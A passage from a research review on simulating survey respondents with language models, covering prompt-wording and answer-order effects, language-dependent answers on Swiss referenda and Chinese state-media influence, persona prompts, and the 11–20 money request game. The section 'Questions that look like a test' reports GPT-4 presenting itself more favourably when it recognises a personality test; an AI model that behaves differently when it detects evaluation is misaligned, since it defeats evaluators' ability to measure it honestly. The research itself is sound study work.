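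Tjuatja and colleagues had no human answers to their rewritten questions, so they could check the direction of a shift but not its size. They found that matching public opinion and reacting to rewording as the public does are separate abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the related GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct matched Americans' answers to the original questions almost equally well, yet reacted very differently to the rewriting. A good match with past poll answers is therefore not enough to qualify a model for the pilots that Horton and colleagues recommend, in which a model helps to choose between wordings.

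Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a larger experiment with 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They changed the answer options in four ways: reversing them, removing "don't know", adding or removing a middle option, and adding a plea after them ("This is very important to my research!"). They changed the question's wording in five ways: introducing three kinds of typing error, replacing five words with synonyms, and paraphrasing the whole question. A tenth version combined the paraphrase with reversed options. Nine models answered every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

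All nine models favoured whichever option came last. When the first option moved to the end of the list, the least affected model chose it 5% more often, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often. People tend to prefer late options when an interviewer reads them aloud and early options when they read a list themselves. The models were given a written list, but their bias resembles that of people who hear the options. It also differs from the preference for the letter A, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found even when A could appear anywhere in the list, though a model may have both biases.

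Paraphrasing a question changed most models' answers more than substituting synonyms did, and combining a paraphrase with reversed options changed nearly all models' answers the most. Answers were also less stable on ten-point scales than on four-point ones. Adding a middle option moved the larger models' answers towards the centre, as it does with people's answers. The plea slightly reduced refusals in some of the larger models and increased them in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.

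Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust, and they recommend using them. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after a change. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often kept the same distribution on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B averaged under 5%. But when the order of the answer options was reversed, Mistral-7B kept its distribution on 68% of questions, compared with 50% for Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger.

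The measure also favors models that never vary their answers. Suppose a model ignores the wording and chooses between two options with equal probability. Two sets of 25 answers from it will have identical counts only about 11% of the time, so it appears sensitive to wording. A model that gives the same answer every time gets a perfect score. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models did answer more randomly when the question stayed the same, so part of their apparent sensitivity is randomness. Some of that randomness would be desirable in a silicon sample, because people's answers vary too.

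### Ways of getting an answer out of a model

A researcher can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in at least three ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible first word pieces of a reply, without generating the reply. They can force a choice, either by instructing the model to pick an option or by blocking every output except the valid options. Or they can let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. These methods often give different answers.

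Röttger and colleagues (2024) made this point with the Political Compass Test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* The test has 62 propositions and places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Models are usually told to pick one of the listed answers. According to the summary in *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), instructions about the answer format, or an order to take a clear stance, changed the option a model chose. Small paraphrases also moved the scores. Röttger and colleagues therefore argue for open-ended questions, since people seldom give chatbots a questionnaire. This is a strong argument for studies of what chatbots tell their users, but a weaker one for simulated polls, where the real respondents did have to pick from a list. Forcing a choice also has a practical advantage, since models rarely gave a usable answer when Rupprecht and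 colleagues tried prompts that didn't force one.

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods of simulating survey answers, using four surveys of political attitudes in the US and Germany. Ten open models received descriptions of the real respondents and predicted their answers, producing 32 million simulated responses in total. The answer options appeared with or without index letters and in the original or reversed order, so each question had four formats. The table gives Fleiss's kappa, which measures how well the answers agree across the four formats. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

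| Size of model | First-token probabilities | Choice restricted to valid options | Model states a probability for each option | Free text, classified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3B | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 7–8B | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 32–70B | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones when they had to produce an answer, but hardly more so when researchers read the first-token probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues relied on those probabilities, so some of the bias they measured may come from their method, at least for the larger post-trained models. However, even the best figure in the table is well below 1.

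The method also affects accuracy. For the 2025 German election, restricting the choice scored about 0.22 higher than first-token probabilities at predicting individual votes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Having the model state a probability for every option was the best method overall for reproducing the distribution of answers within a group. It brought the simulated groups much closer to the real ones in both German elections but made no significant difference for the 2016 US election. Letting a model reason before answering did not consistently improve results. The prompts described the model as a political scientist predicting a response, so the stated probabilities are forecasts about a person rather than the answers of a simulated respondent.

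In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reported prompt sensitivity to how answers are scored. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, six sets of questions with right answers, each in 12 differently worded templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When they instead let the model write its answer and had a second model judge whether it was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

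This is a serious objection to the early work on layout. Sclar and colleagues' main results also rest on comparing the probabilities of the options. They report even larger gaps when they scored the written output instead, but they only checked whether it began with the expected answer. However, a steady average can conceal changes in single answers. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the written answers, and for 27% of the questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The changes in the two directions roughly cancel out in a test score. They would do less harm to a poll's headline figure than to a digital twin, which has to get one person's answer right.

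The objection also applies only partly to opinion surveys. A judge can remove errors in reading the answer by recognising that "B" and "the second option" mean the same thing. But if a model writes "agree" to one wording and "disagree" to another, no scoring method will reconcile the two. In Ahnert and colleagues' table, changing how researchers read the answers raised agreement in the largest models from 0.27 to about 0.75, so the reading method caused much, but not all, of the sensitivity.

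### Questions that look like a test

The surrounding questions can also change a model's answer. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 describes itself more favourably when it can detect that it is taking a personality test. A model standing in for people can therefore answer the same items differently when they are presented together than when they are presented one at a time. People normally see the whole questionnaire, which is a reason to present it whole to the model, but the models described themselves most favourably in that condition.

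The pattern extends from personality to values. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests of language models, Ye and colleagues found that models avoid reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them when the prompt describes a situation.

Newer models still describe themselves favourably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average personality scores on a five-point scale for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. On neuroticism they scored 1.96, 1.98 and 2.11, against a human average of 3.04. On conscientiousness GPT-5 scored 4.69, against 4.12 for GPT-4o and 3.55 for people. GPT-5 did not exaggerate every attractive trait, since it scored 3.10 on extraversion, close to the human 3.18. The questionnaire was presented in only one way, so these results can't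 show whether GPT-5 would answer differently if the items looked less like a test.

### Differences between prompts and differences between models

The strongest evidence that phrasing matters little comes from political questionnaires. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave seven models three such tests, including the Political Compass, with ten different introductions based on those of Röttger and colleagues. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores went with the model and how much with the introduction:

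η² = variation between the averages for each model (or each introduction) / total variation

The model accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation, depending on the political axis, and the introduction for 0.4% to 1.7%.

This result doesn't show that wording is harmless, for two reasons. Sakhawat and colleagues left the test items unchanged, because a reworded test would need new validation, so the result covers only the text before the questions. And η² depends on which models are compared. If the introductions move scores by a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the models differ from one another by a standard deviation of 3 points, the introductions account for 1% of the variation. If the models differ by only 0.5 points, the same introductions account for 26%. This share is relevant to choosing a model, but someone who has already chosen one needs to know how far the introductions move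 scores, which is 0.3 points in both cases.

Other studies support parts of both positions. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on a scoring task and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. For most of the models, the average over all 58 prompts was also more accurate than any single prompt, so averaging over several wordings may help in the same way as shuffling the answer options. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that phrasing significantly changed scores, while settings such as temperature had little effect. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), which used small older models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the raw scores for the next word than the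 question did.

An apparent effect of language can depend on how particular test items are worded. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further to the right on the economic axis of the official Political Compass in Spanish than in English. With paraphrased items, the difference was −0.03.

A simulated experiment should find the same effect when its prompt is paraphrased. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests this on Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers wrote 224 profiles of people who inject drugs, gave each profile two different housing situations, and asked the models about outcomes such as overdoses and injecting in public. They then paraphrased the prompt and counted how often the effect of housing kept its direction. The share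 of profiles in which it did ranged from 32% to 100% across nine outcomes and three models. No model was the most stable on every outcome. For overdoses, the share was 100% with DeepSeek, 49% with Claude and 32% with GPT-OSS. For injecting in public, it was 100% with Claude, 99% with GPT-OSS and 75% with DeepSeek.

The count includes "no effect" as a third direction, so a profile that goes from a tiny effect to none counts as a change, and the low figures may partly reflect small effects. Even so, a simulated experiment should at least get the direction of an effect right. A researcher who ran only one wording on GPT-OSS could not have known that another wording would give a different direction for most of the profiles.

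Clearer questions help with some of this. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) found that putting verbal labels on the ends of the answer scale moved the simulated divide between political groups closer to the real one. But the simulated people still differed from one another less than real people do, and their answers still depended on the order of presentation.

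## Experiments that change only the language

Before each national referendum, Swiss voters get an official booklet that explains the proposals in German, French, Italian or Romansh. The government publishes all four versions, so they make a better test of language than questions a researcher quickly translated. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave the booklets to nine leading models from nine companies and asked the models to vote.

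### The same referendum in four languages

Barmettler used 48 federal votes from March 2021 to March 2026, on subjects such as tax, health care and immigration. In the main test, the prompt contained the booklet's short summary and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" in the prompt's language. The temperature was zero, so chance should have had little influence. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German prompts, which left eight models to compare. The table's second column gives the share of votes on which a model's answers agreed across languages, and the other columns give its share of yes answers in each language.

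| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in Romansh | Yes in French | Yes in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 13% | 17% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 54% | 50% | 40% |
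| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 58% | 54% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 82% | 19% | 38% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on one vote and Mistral on 24. A model's total number of yes answers can stay similar across languages even when individual answers change. Qwen changed its answer on eight of the 48 proposals but said yes to about half of them in every language, because its switches from yes to no and from no to yes roughly cancelled out.

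The consistency scores should also be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Grok and Qwen have the same score, but Grok said no to nearly everything. If its answers in the four languages had been statistically independent, it would still have said no in all four on about 61% of the votes (0.94 × 0.83 × 0.90 × 0.87). Under the same assumption, Qwen's four answers would have matched on only about 12%. The score is therefore much stronger evidence that Qwen was responding to the proposals than that Grok was.

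Llama's 94% in Italian means it supported 45 of the 48 proposals. By Barmettler's classification, yes was the progressive choice on 23 of the proposals and the conservative choice on 17, so Llama must have supported nearly all of both kinds. Its Italian answers therefore show a habit of saying yes rather than a political position. This can't be only a problem of rare languages, because the internet has a lot of Italian text.

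GPT-5.4's near-perfect consistency may come partly from memorization. Its German answers matched the real result in 98% of the votes, and a model that has memorized the results can repeat them in any language. Barmettler compared votes from before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in the models' agreement with the results, but there were few later votes to compare. Barmettler also points out that memorization would make answers more consistent, so it can't explain the inconsistency of Mistral and Llama. That is right, but we still don't know how much of GPT-5.4's score comes from memorization. The title and date of each vote also stayed in German in all four versions, which may have made every model look a little more consistent than a full translation would have.

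The type of question also mattered. Barmettler gave the models, in German only, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare their views with those of candidates. On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats an average of 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referenda, they agreed with the Social Democrats 22 points less than with Die Mitte. Part of the change may come from the answer format, since the questionnaire offered four options and the referenda two.

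### Missing answers and mistranslations

Of Mistral's usable answers, 17% were yes in German (8 of 48) and 82% were yes in Romansh (about 23 of 28), a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Mistral gave no usable answer to the other 20 Romansh prompts, or 42% of them. The Romansh yes rate would be 48% if all the missing answers were counted as no and 90% if they were all counted as yes.

A fairer comparison uses only the 28 proposals that Mistral answered in both languages. Even if all eight of its German yes answers were among them, its German yes rate on those proposals would be 29%, so Mistral did say yes much more often in Romansh when it answered. But we don't know how it would have voted in Romansh on the other 20 proposals, so it is wrong to describe the change as "from 17% to 82%".

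Missing answers also raise the consistency score. Barmettler leaves them out before checking whether the answers agree, so a vote counts as fully consistent if Mistral answered "no" in three languages and didn't answer in Romansh. Filling in the missing answers could only preserve or break agreement, so Mistral's true score can't be higher than 50%. Barmettler's program also treated ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs as refusals, so some answers may be missing because a model didn't follow the one-word instruction in a language it handles badly.

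Refusals also depended on the language in other models, in ways that were hard to predict. With the longer versions of the booklet, Grok refused 50–73% of the French prompts and 22–27% of the German ones. Gemini refused nearly all the short German prompts but only 13% of those that included the full text. In an older case that Barmettler cites, Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Anyone using Bard as a stand-in for Russian speakers would have had answers to only the few questions it didn't refuse. A simulation in several languages should therefore report the share of missing answers for each language and compare answers only on questions that were answered in every language.

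Mistranslation is harder to spot, because the model gives a usable answer to a slightly different question. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, seven open models rated humans and AI systems on various qualities. With English prompts they rated humans 0.44 points higher on emotional perceptiveness, and with Chinese prompts there was no difference. The wording, rather than culture, may explain this gap, because when the researchers translated the Chinese term back into English, they found that it stressed consideration for others rather than sensitivity to emotions. For intrinsic worth, where the check found the wording equivalent, the human advantage was still larger in English (0.46) than in Chinese (0.26), though that difference only just reached statistical significance.

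Back-translation can miss differences in tone, because a sentence can translate back correctly and still sound more formal or more loaded to a native speaker. Paraphrasing the question within each language is another useful check. GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish would fail this check, because it disappeared when researchers paraphrased the test items.

### Whether answers move towards the speakers' views

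In an early test, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) put questions from international surveys to a model trained as an assistant. Translating the questions did not reliably make the model's answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. Its answers did move towards a particular country's when it was asked to take that country's perspective. A researcher who wants to simulate Italians may reasonably hope that asking in Italian is enough, because if a prompt changes the weight a model gives to different kinds of speaker, a prompt in Italian should favour people who write Italian.

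A newer test uses Swiss referenda, because Switzerland's German-speaking and French-speaking regions often vote differently, for example on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union. If prompting a model in French made it answer more like French-speaking Swiss, its French and German answers should differ most on the referenda that divided the regions most. Barmettler found no such relationship (the correlation was −0.23 and not statistically significant). With 48 votes, though, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so it could have missed a modest effect.

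The best-known positive result is in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025). The researchers gave models the same psychological measures in Chinese and English. Answers in Chinese put more weight on relationships and context, while answers in English were more individualist and analytic. These differences match those that cultural psychologists have reported between people in China and the United States. According to Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, the researchers tested a version of GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and ran each measure 100 times in each language.

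In one task, the models chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues, and they chose circles with more overlap in Chinese than in English. In another, they judged an argument that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. The models were more likely to accept the argument's logic in English. The language also changed practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that GPT, choosing between two insurance slogans, preferred the one about "your future" in English and the one about "your family's future" in Chinese.

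Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that the study used two models and only 4 to 12 items per task. The objection is fair, because running one item a hundred times gives a precise estimate for that item but doesn't show how models would answer others. Sun and Wang wrote new items, 30 to 60 for each of four main experiments, and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5. The language had no overall effect in any of the four experiments. Among individual models, it made a significant difference for two on social orientation, three on explaining people's behaviour, two on predicting changes in relationships and none on judging logical arguments.

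However, Sun and Wang changed more than the models and the items. They ran everything at temperature zero and required a reason for each answer. In the task on explaining behaviour, they also told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction in English was enough to produce answers like those the models gave in Chinese, so the instruction could have hidden much of any language effect in this task. Sun and Wang also couldn't repeat the original study exactly because they didn't have its items and prompts. Their results are good reason to doubt that Chinese prompts make models in general answer like Chinese people, but they don't settle whether the prompts had that effect on the 2023 version of GPT-4.

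Political tests in more languages also give little support to the idea of a fixed culture for each language. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. Each model took the test with 300 combinations of language, wording, layout and option order. Changing the language typically shifted the result by 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to 10. In every language, a model told to answer as a left-libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the compass than to the opposite one. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian caused shifts about as large as French and German did, so the amount of training text in a language doesn't seem to explain the shifts.

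Debevc and colleagues call these shifts drift and say they don't reflect distinct cultural reasoning. They may be right, but they had no answers from speakers of the 14 languages to compare with, and a real difference between two publics could also be half a point. They also read the models' answers from the probabilities of the option labels, which Ahnert and colleagues found less stable than letting larger models write an answer. *Clash of Languages* (2026) suggests that the shift between languages also varies by topic. It compared where models placed the neutral position on 14 topics in 16 languages. Portuguese and Chinese differed most overall, but on some topics the gap between them narrowed or reversed. A correction such as "move every Portuguese answer half a point" would therefore make the answers on some topics worse.

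### What a language's texts contain

The clearest evidence that prompt language systematically changes answers comes from questions about governments. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state media material in the text used to train models. When they trained an open model further on such material, its answers about China's institutions and leaders became more positive. They then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that for questions about China, human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, the difference was no larger than chance. Fortune (2026) gives figures of 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

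The pattern extends beyond China. In a test with 37 countries, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research, reports that GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern across 38 countries. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but the training experiment makes it much more convincing.

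This result is awkward for anyone who uses a model in place of people, because prompting in a language may well move answers towards the texts written in it, and those texts aren't a sample of its speakers' opinions. Where the state controls the press, the texts may differ greatly from what people think. A Chinese prompt can then produce simulated respondents who repeat the views in the newspapers, and a researcher who expects Chinese respondents to be more favourable to their government might take this as a sign that the simulation works.

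GPT-5.5's behaviour may be compatible with GPT-5.4's consistency on the Swiss votes, because the tests differed. Barmettler's prompts supplied an official text and allowed only yes or no, while the country tests asked open questions and recorded which of two answers was more favourable. Such a comparison can detect a difference in tone that may be too slight to turn a yes into a no, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

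### Doctors, patients and stated identities

Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, did compare models' answers with people's. They asked 348 professionals in medicine, language technology and anthropology in Germany, Spain and the United States whether an AI system should give the same answer to a medical question in every language, or adapt it to the culture associated with the language. They then asked 11 open models, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3, the same question, using personas that combined a profession and a country. The table shows the share of medical professionals, real and simulated, who wanted the same answer in every language.

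| | United States / English | Spain / Spanish | Germany / German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals, by country | 43% | 53% | 65% |
| Models as medical professionals, by prompt language | 84% | 79% | 69% |

The models put the three in the reverse order. Changing the country in the persona didn't help either, since support stayed high for all three countries when the prompts were in English. With English prompts, the models also overstated support among language technologists (80%, against 61% of those surveyed). They came close to the survey result for anthropologists, most of whom favour adaptation.

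The human figures in the table compare countries, not languages, because respondents could choose the language of their questionnaire. Each figure is based on only 53 to 60 respondents, but the difference between American and German medical professionals was still statistically significant. A researcher who had simulated German doctors in German would have come within a few points of the human figure, but for the wrong reason, since the same method is about 40 points off for American doctors in English.

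A prompt's language and its stated cultural setting can change a model's answers in opposite directions. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o rated how depressed a person in a short description was. Its average rating was 68.2 with the key message in English and 66.7 with it in Chinese. But the rating was higher when the description was about Chinese people living in China (68.6) than when it was about Americans (66.3). Someone who assumed that a Chinese prompt has the same effect as a description of a Chinese person would have predicted one of these changes in the wrong direction. Language had a larger effect on the model's advice: it put the likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81 in English and 72 in Chinese.

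A persona prompt is supposed to settle who is speaking, but the language of the prompt can override it. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, illustrate this with a British user who asks a question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They gave three open models 391 multiple-choice items about everyday life in eight languages, with all references to countries removed, and measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa:

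κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of language pairs in which the answers agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Their version treats each invalid answer as its own category, so an invalid answer never agrees with any other answer. If a model says no in three languages and refuses in the fourth, three of the six pairs agree and P_o for that question is 0.5. Barmettler's rule counts the same answers as perfect agreement.

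Without a persona, kappa was 0.31 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.58 for Gemma-2-27B. Telling the model it was a person from a particular country raised these figures only to 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62 on average. The answers matched the country in the persona 42%, 50% and 58% of the time. All three models date from 2024 and are fairly small, and agreement rose with size, so the strongest models of 2026 may well follow a persona better. The British example is still a concern for anyone who builds digital twins of people and prompts them in another language.

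Resck and colleagues also trained the models to give the answer that most languages already agreed on. This raised kappa by 0.07 to 0.10, but the share of Llama's answers that matched the persona's country fell from 50% to 43%. Consistency across languages doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that gives the American answer in every language would be a poor stand-in for a Mexican.

### Inside multilingual models

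A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers that represent the text. Only the last layer's numbers become probabilities for the next word piece. In an influential account summarised in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026), Wu and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent a question in much the same way whatever its language, and that later layers put the result into the language of the prompt. English shapes the shared part most because so much of the training text is in English. Wang and colleagues trace inconsistent answers to failures in the last step, when the model turns the shared concept into a word in a particular language.

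If this account is right, answers typical of a language's home country should appear in the model's later layers. A small intervention should also be enough to make a model prompted in English give the answers it normally gives in another language.

Resck and colleagues tested the first prediction by applying the model's final output step to the numbers from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, answers typical of the country associated with the prompt's language, such as Indonesia for Indonesian, became much more common at around layers 22 to 25, where agreement between languages also jumped. This could be because the early layers don't yet contain a readable answer, which would make almost any pattern seem to appear late. They therefore checked whether answers typical of each country rose fastest when the prompt was in that country's language. This was true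 for seven of the eight countries in Llama, and the pattern was similar but weaker in the other two models. These results are evidence about when the answer becomes readable, but showing that the late layers cause it would require changing those layers and checking whether the answer changes.

Manev's experiments come closer to that. They use factual questions with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of a person with two passports. Across four models, the answers differed most between languages for a person's occupation and least for capital cities. Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, in three ways:

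- a prompt that asks the model to take the perspective of someone from the target population;
- steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to one layer while the model works, calculated from the difference between answers preferred in English and in the other language;
- a small amount of extra training on pairs of such answers.

Manev tested each method on three languages with three ways of choosing the contrasting answers, nine cases in all. The prompt and the steering each moved the English answers closer to the target in eight cases, and the training did so in all nine. Steering worked best in late layers for German and Spanish, but sometimes in earlier layers for Bulgarian, and it needed careful tuning. Manev judges the simple prompt the best method overall because it also carried over to other questions and did less damage elsewhere. So the "German" answers were already available to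 the model, and the language of the prompt affected which answers it gave.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) reported something similar for facts that a model seems not to know. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were told to work out where a fact comes from, choose a suitable language and reason in it before answering in the language of the question. On facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of the tested languages, this raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Reasoning in the language of the question raised it by about 6 points, and going through English by about 9.

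These findings apply only partly to opinions. The same late steps probably help to select an opinion, and researchers can also shift a model's values from inside. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by changing the internal numbers while a model chooses between two responses to a dilemma. But if a model supports a policy in Japanese and opposes it in English, there is no right answer to recover, as there is when it knows a fact in Japanese and misses it in English. A majority vote over 13 languages would not give the opinion of any actual public. The state-media results also suggest that the difference doesn't always arise in the last step. A model that has read different claims about a government in Chinese and in English may have learned different things to say about it.

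### Bilingual respondents

People don't always answer a question the same way in two languages, even when the translation is faithful, so translation isn't always the irrelevant feature that all of this assumes. *Implicit bias in digital health* explains that the language of a questionnaire can bring a different cultural framework to mind and change the answers, which survey researchers call a "language-of-interview effect". A model standing in for a bilingual person should therefore change its answers a little with the language too.

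Comparing people from different countries makes it easy to overestimate the size of that movement. *Limits of a Second Language* cites research in which Westerners tended to group words by category and Chinese people by theme, and warns that some differences of this kind may depend on the task. People in two countries also differ in schooling, news and much else besides language, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how a change of language affects one person. To measure that effect, a researcher has to recruit people who speak both languages well and randomly assign the language of the questionnaire.

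In an invented example, people in China average 5.0 on a seven-point scale of loyalty to the group, and Americans average 4.0. Bilingual people in China average 5.0 when answering in Chinese and 4.8 in English. A model that scores 5.0 in Chinese and 4.0 in English matches both national averages, so it would suit a researcher comparing the two countries. But as a digital twin of a bilingual customer, it makes the effect of language five times too large. A model that gave the same answers in both languages would be more accurate for that purpose.

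## Economic games and moral dilemmas presented in different ways

Researchers can describe an economic game in several languages, or give the player different roles, while keeping the payoffs the same. If the answers change anyway, the presentation must have caused the change. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* with a game whose rules fit into three sentences.

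### The 11–20 money request game

Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing what the other will ask for. Each player receives the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed the game to measure how many steps ahead people think. Asking for 20 guarantees the largest sure amount but can't win the bonus. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which pays 39. But the other player may have worked that out too and ask for 19, and then 18 is better, because it pays 38. One more step leads to 17, which pays 37 if the other player asks for 18. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player makes the obvious choice without thinking about the opponent, and a level-k player gives the best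 reply to a player at level k − 1. In this game:

request at level k = 20 − k

Each step down from 20 gives up one guaranteed shekel, so a level-k request pays more on average than the safe request of 20 only if the chance of winning the bonus is above k/20, which is 15% for a request of 17.

Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv play the game for real money. 32% asked for 17, 30% for 18, 12% for 19 and 6% for 20. The other 20% asked for 11 to 16 and often said they had guessed. Most of those who chose 17, 18 or 19 described the steps above. Against this group, 17 was also the most profitable request, earning an average of 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels, compared with 20.2 for 19.

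Gao and colleagues gave the game to eight models between February and April 2024: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four of Llama 2 and 3. Each model played 1,000 separate sessions at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-4 answered 19 every time. Claude 3 Opus nearly always answered 19 and Claude 3 Sonnet 20. These answers correspond to levels 1 and 0, while most students reached level 2 or 3. GPT-3.5 was the exception among the better-known models, averaging 15.5. Its answers also varied more than the students', with a standard deviation of 2.6 against about 2.0. All eight distributions differed significantly from the students'.

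### Roles, languages and demographic profiles

Gao and colleagues then told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that they were "rational" or "human" players, or translated the rules. The table shows the average request and the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the students' answers, converted from the paper's natural logarithms to a scale from 0 to 1. The students' average request was 17.1.

| Prompt | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, divergence | GPT-3.5, average | GPT-3.5, divergence |
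|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no role | 19.0 | 0.72 | 15.5 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 20.0 | 0.81 | 17.5 | 0.55 |
| Spanish | 19.2 | 0.65 | 15.1 | 0.89 |
| German | 19.0 | 0.70 | 18.1 | 0.69 |
| "Rational" player | 19.0 | 0.72 | 15.3 | 0.77 |
| "Human" player | 19.0 | 0.72 | 15.3 | 0.76 |

GPT-4's answer changed by only one shekel, from 19 in English to 20 in Chinese, but the change appeared in nearly every session. GPT-3.5's average moved by up to 2.6 shekels. In Chinese, its average was close to the students', but its distribution was still far from theirs. Adding the word "human" had no effect on GPT-4 and made GPT-3.5 less like the students, so it would not have helped a researcher get more human answers from either model.

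The table shows that the answers are unstable, but not which of the shifts between languages are wrong, because Gao and colleagues had no Chinese, Spanish or German players to compare with. English isn't necessarily the right language either, because the published English rules are a translation of the forms the students read.

To test demographic profiles, Gao and colleagues recruited 143 Americans to play the game and recorded their age, gender, race, income, education, religion, employment and marital status. Adding these profiles to the prompts made the models' answers neither more varied nor more human, even though the American players reasoned less deeply than the Tel Aviv students and so should have been easier for the models to match. The difference between the two groups also means there is no single human answer for a model to reproduce.

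### Attempts to make the models play like people

Some popular prompting tricks barely changed the answers of the largest models. These included asking for step-by-step reasoning, telling the model to take a deep breath, and saying that the task was important for the user's career.

Worked examples had a large effect, mainly because the models imitated them. When the three examples showed choices of 18, 19 and 20, GPT-3.5 averaged 17.8. When they showed 11, 12 and 13, it answered 14 every time. Gao and colleagues compare this to a demand effect, in which the model infers from the examples what answer the user expects.

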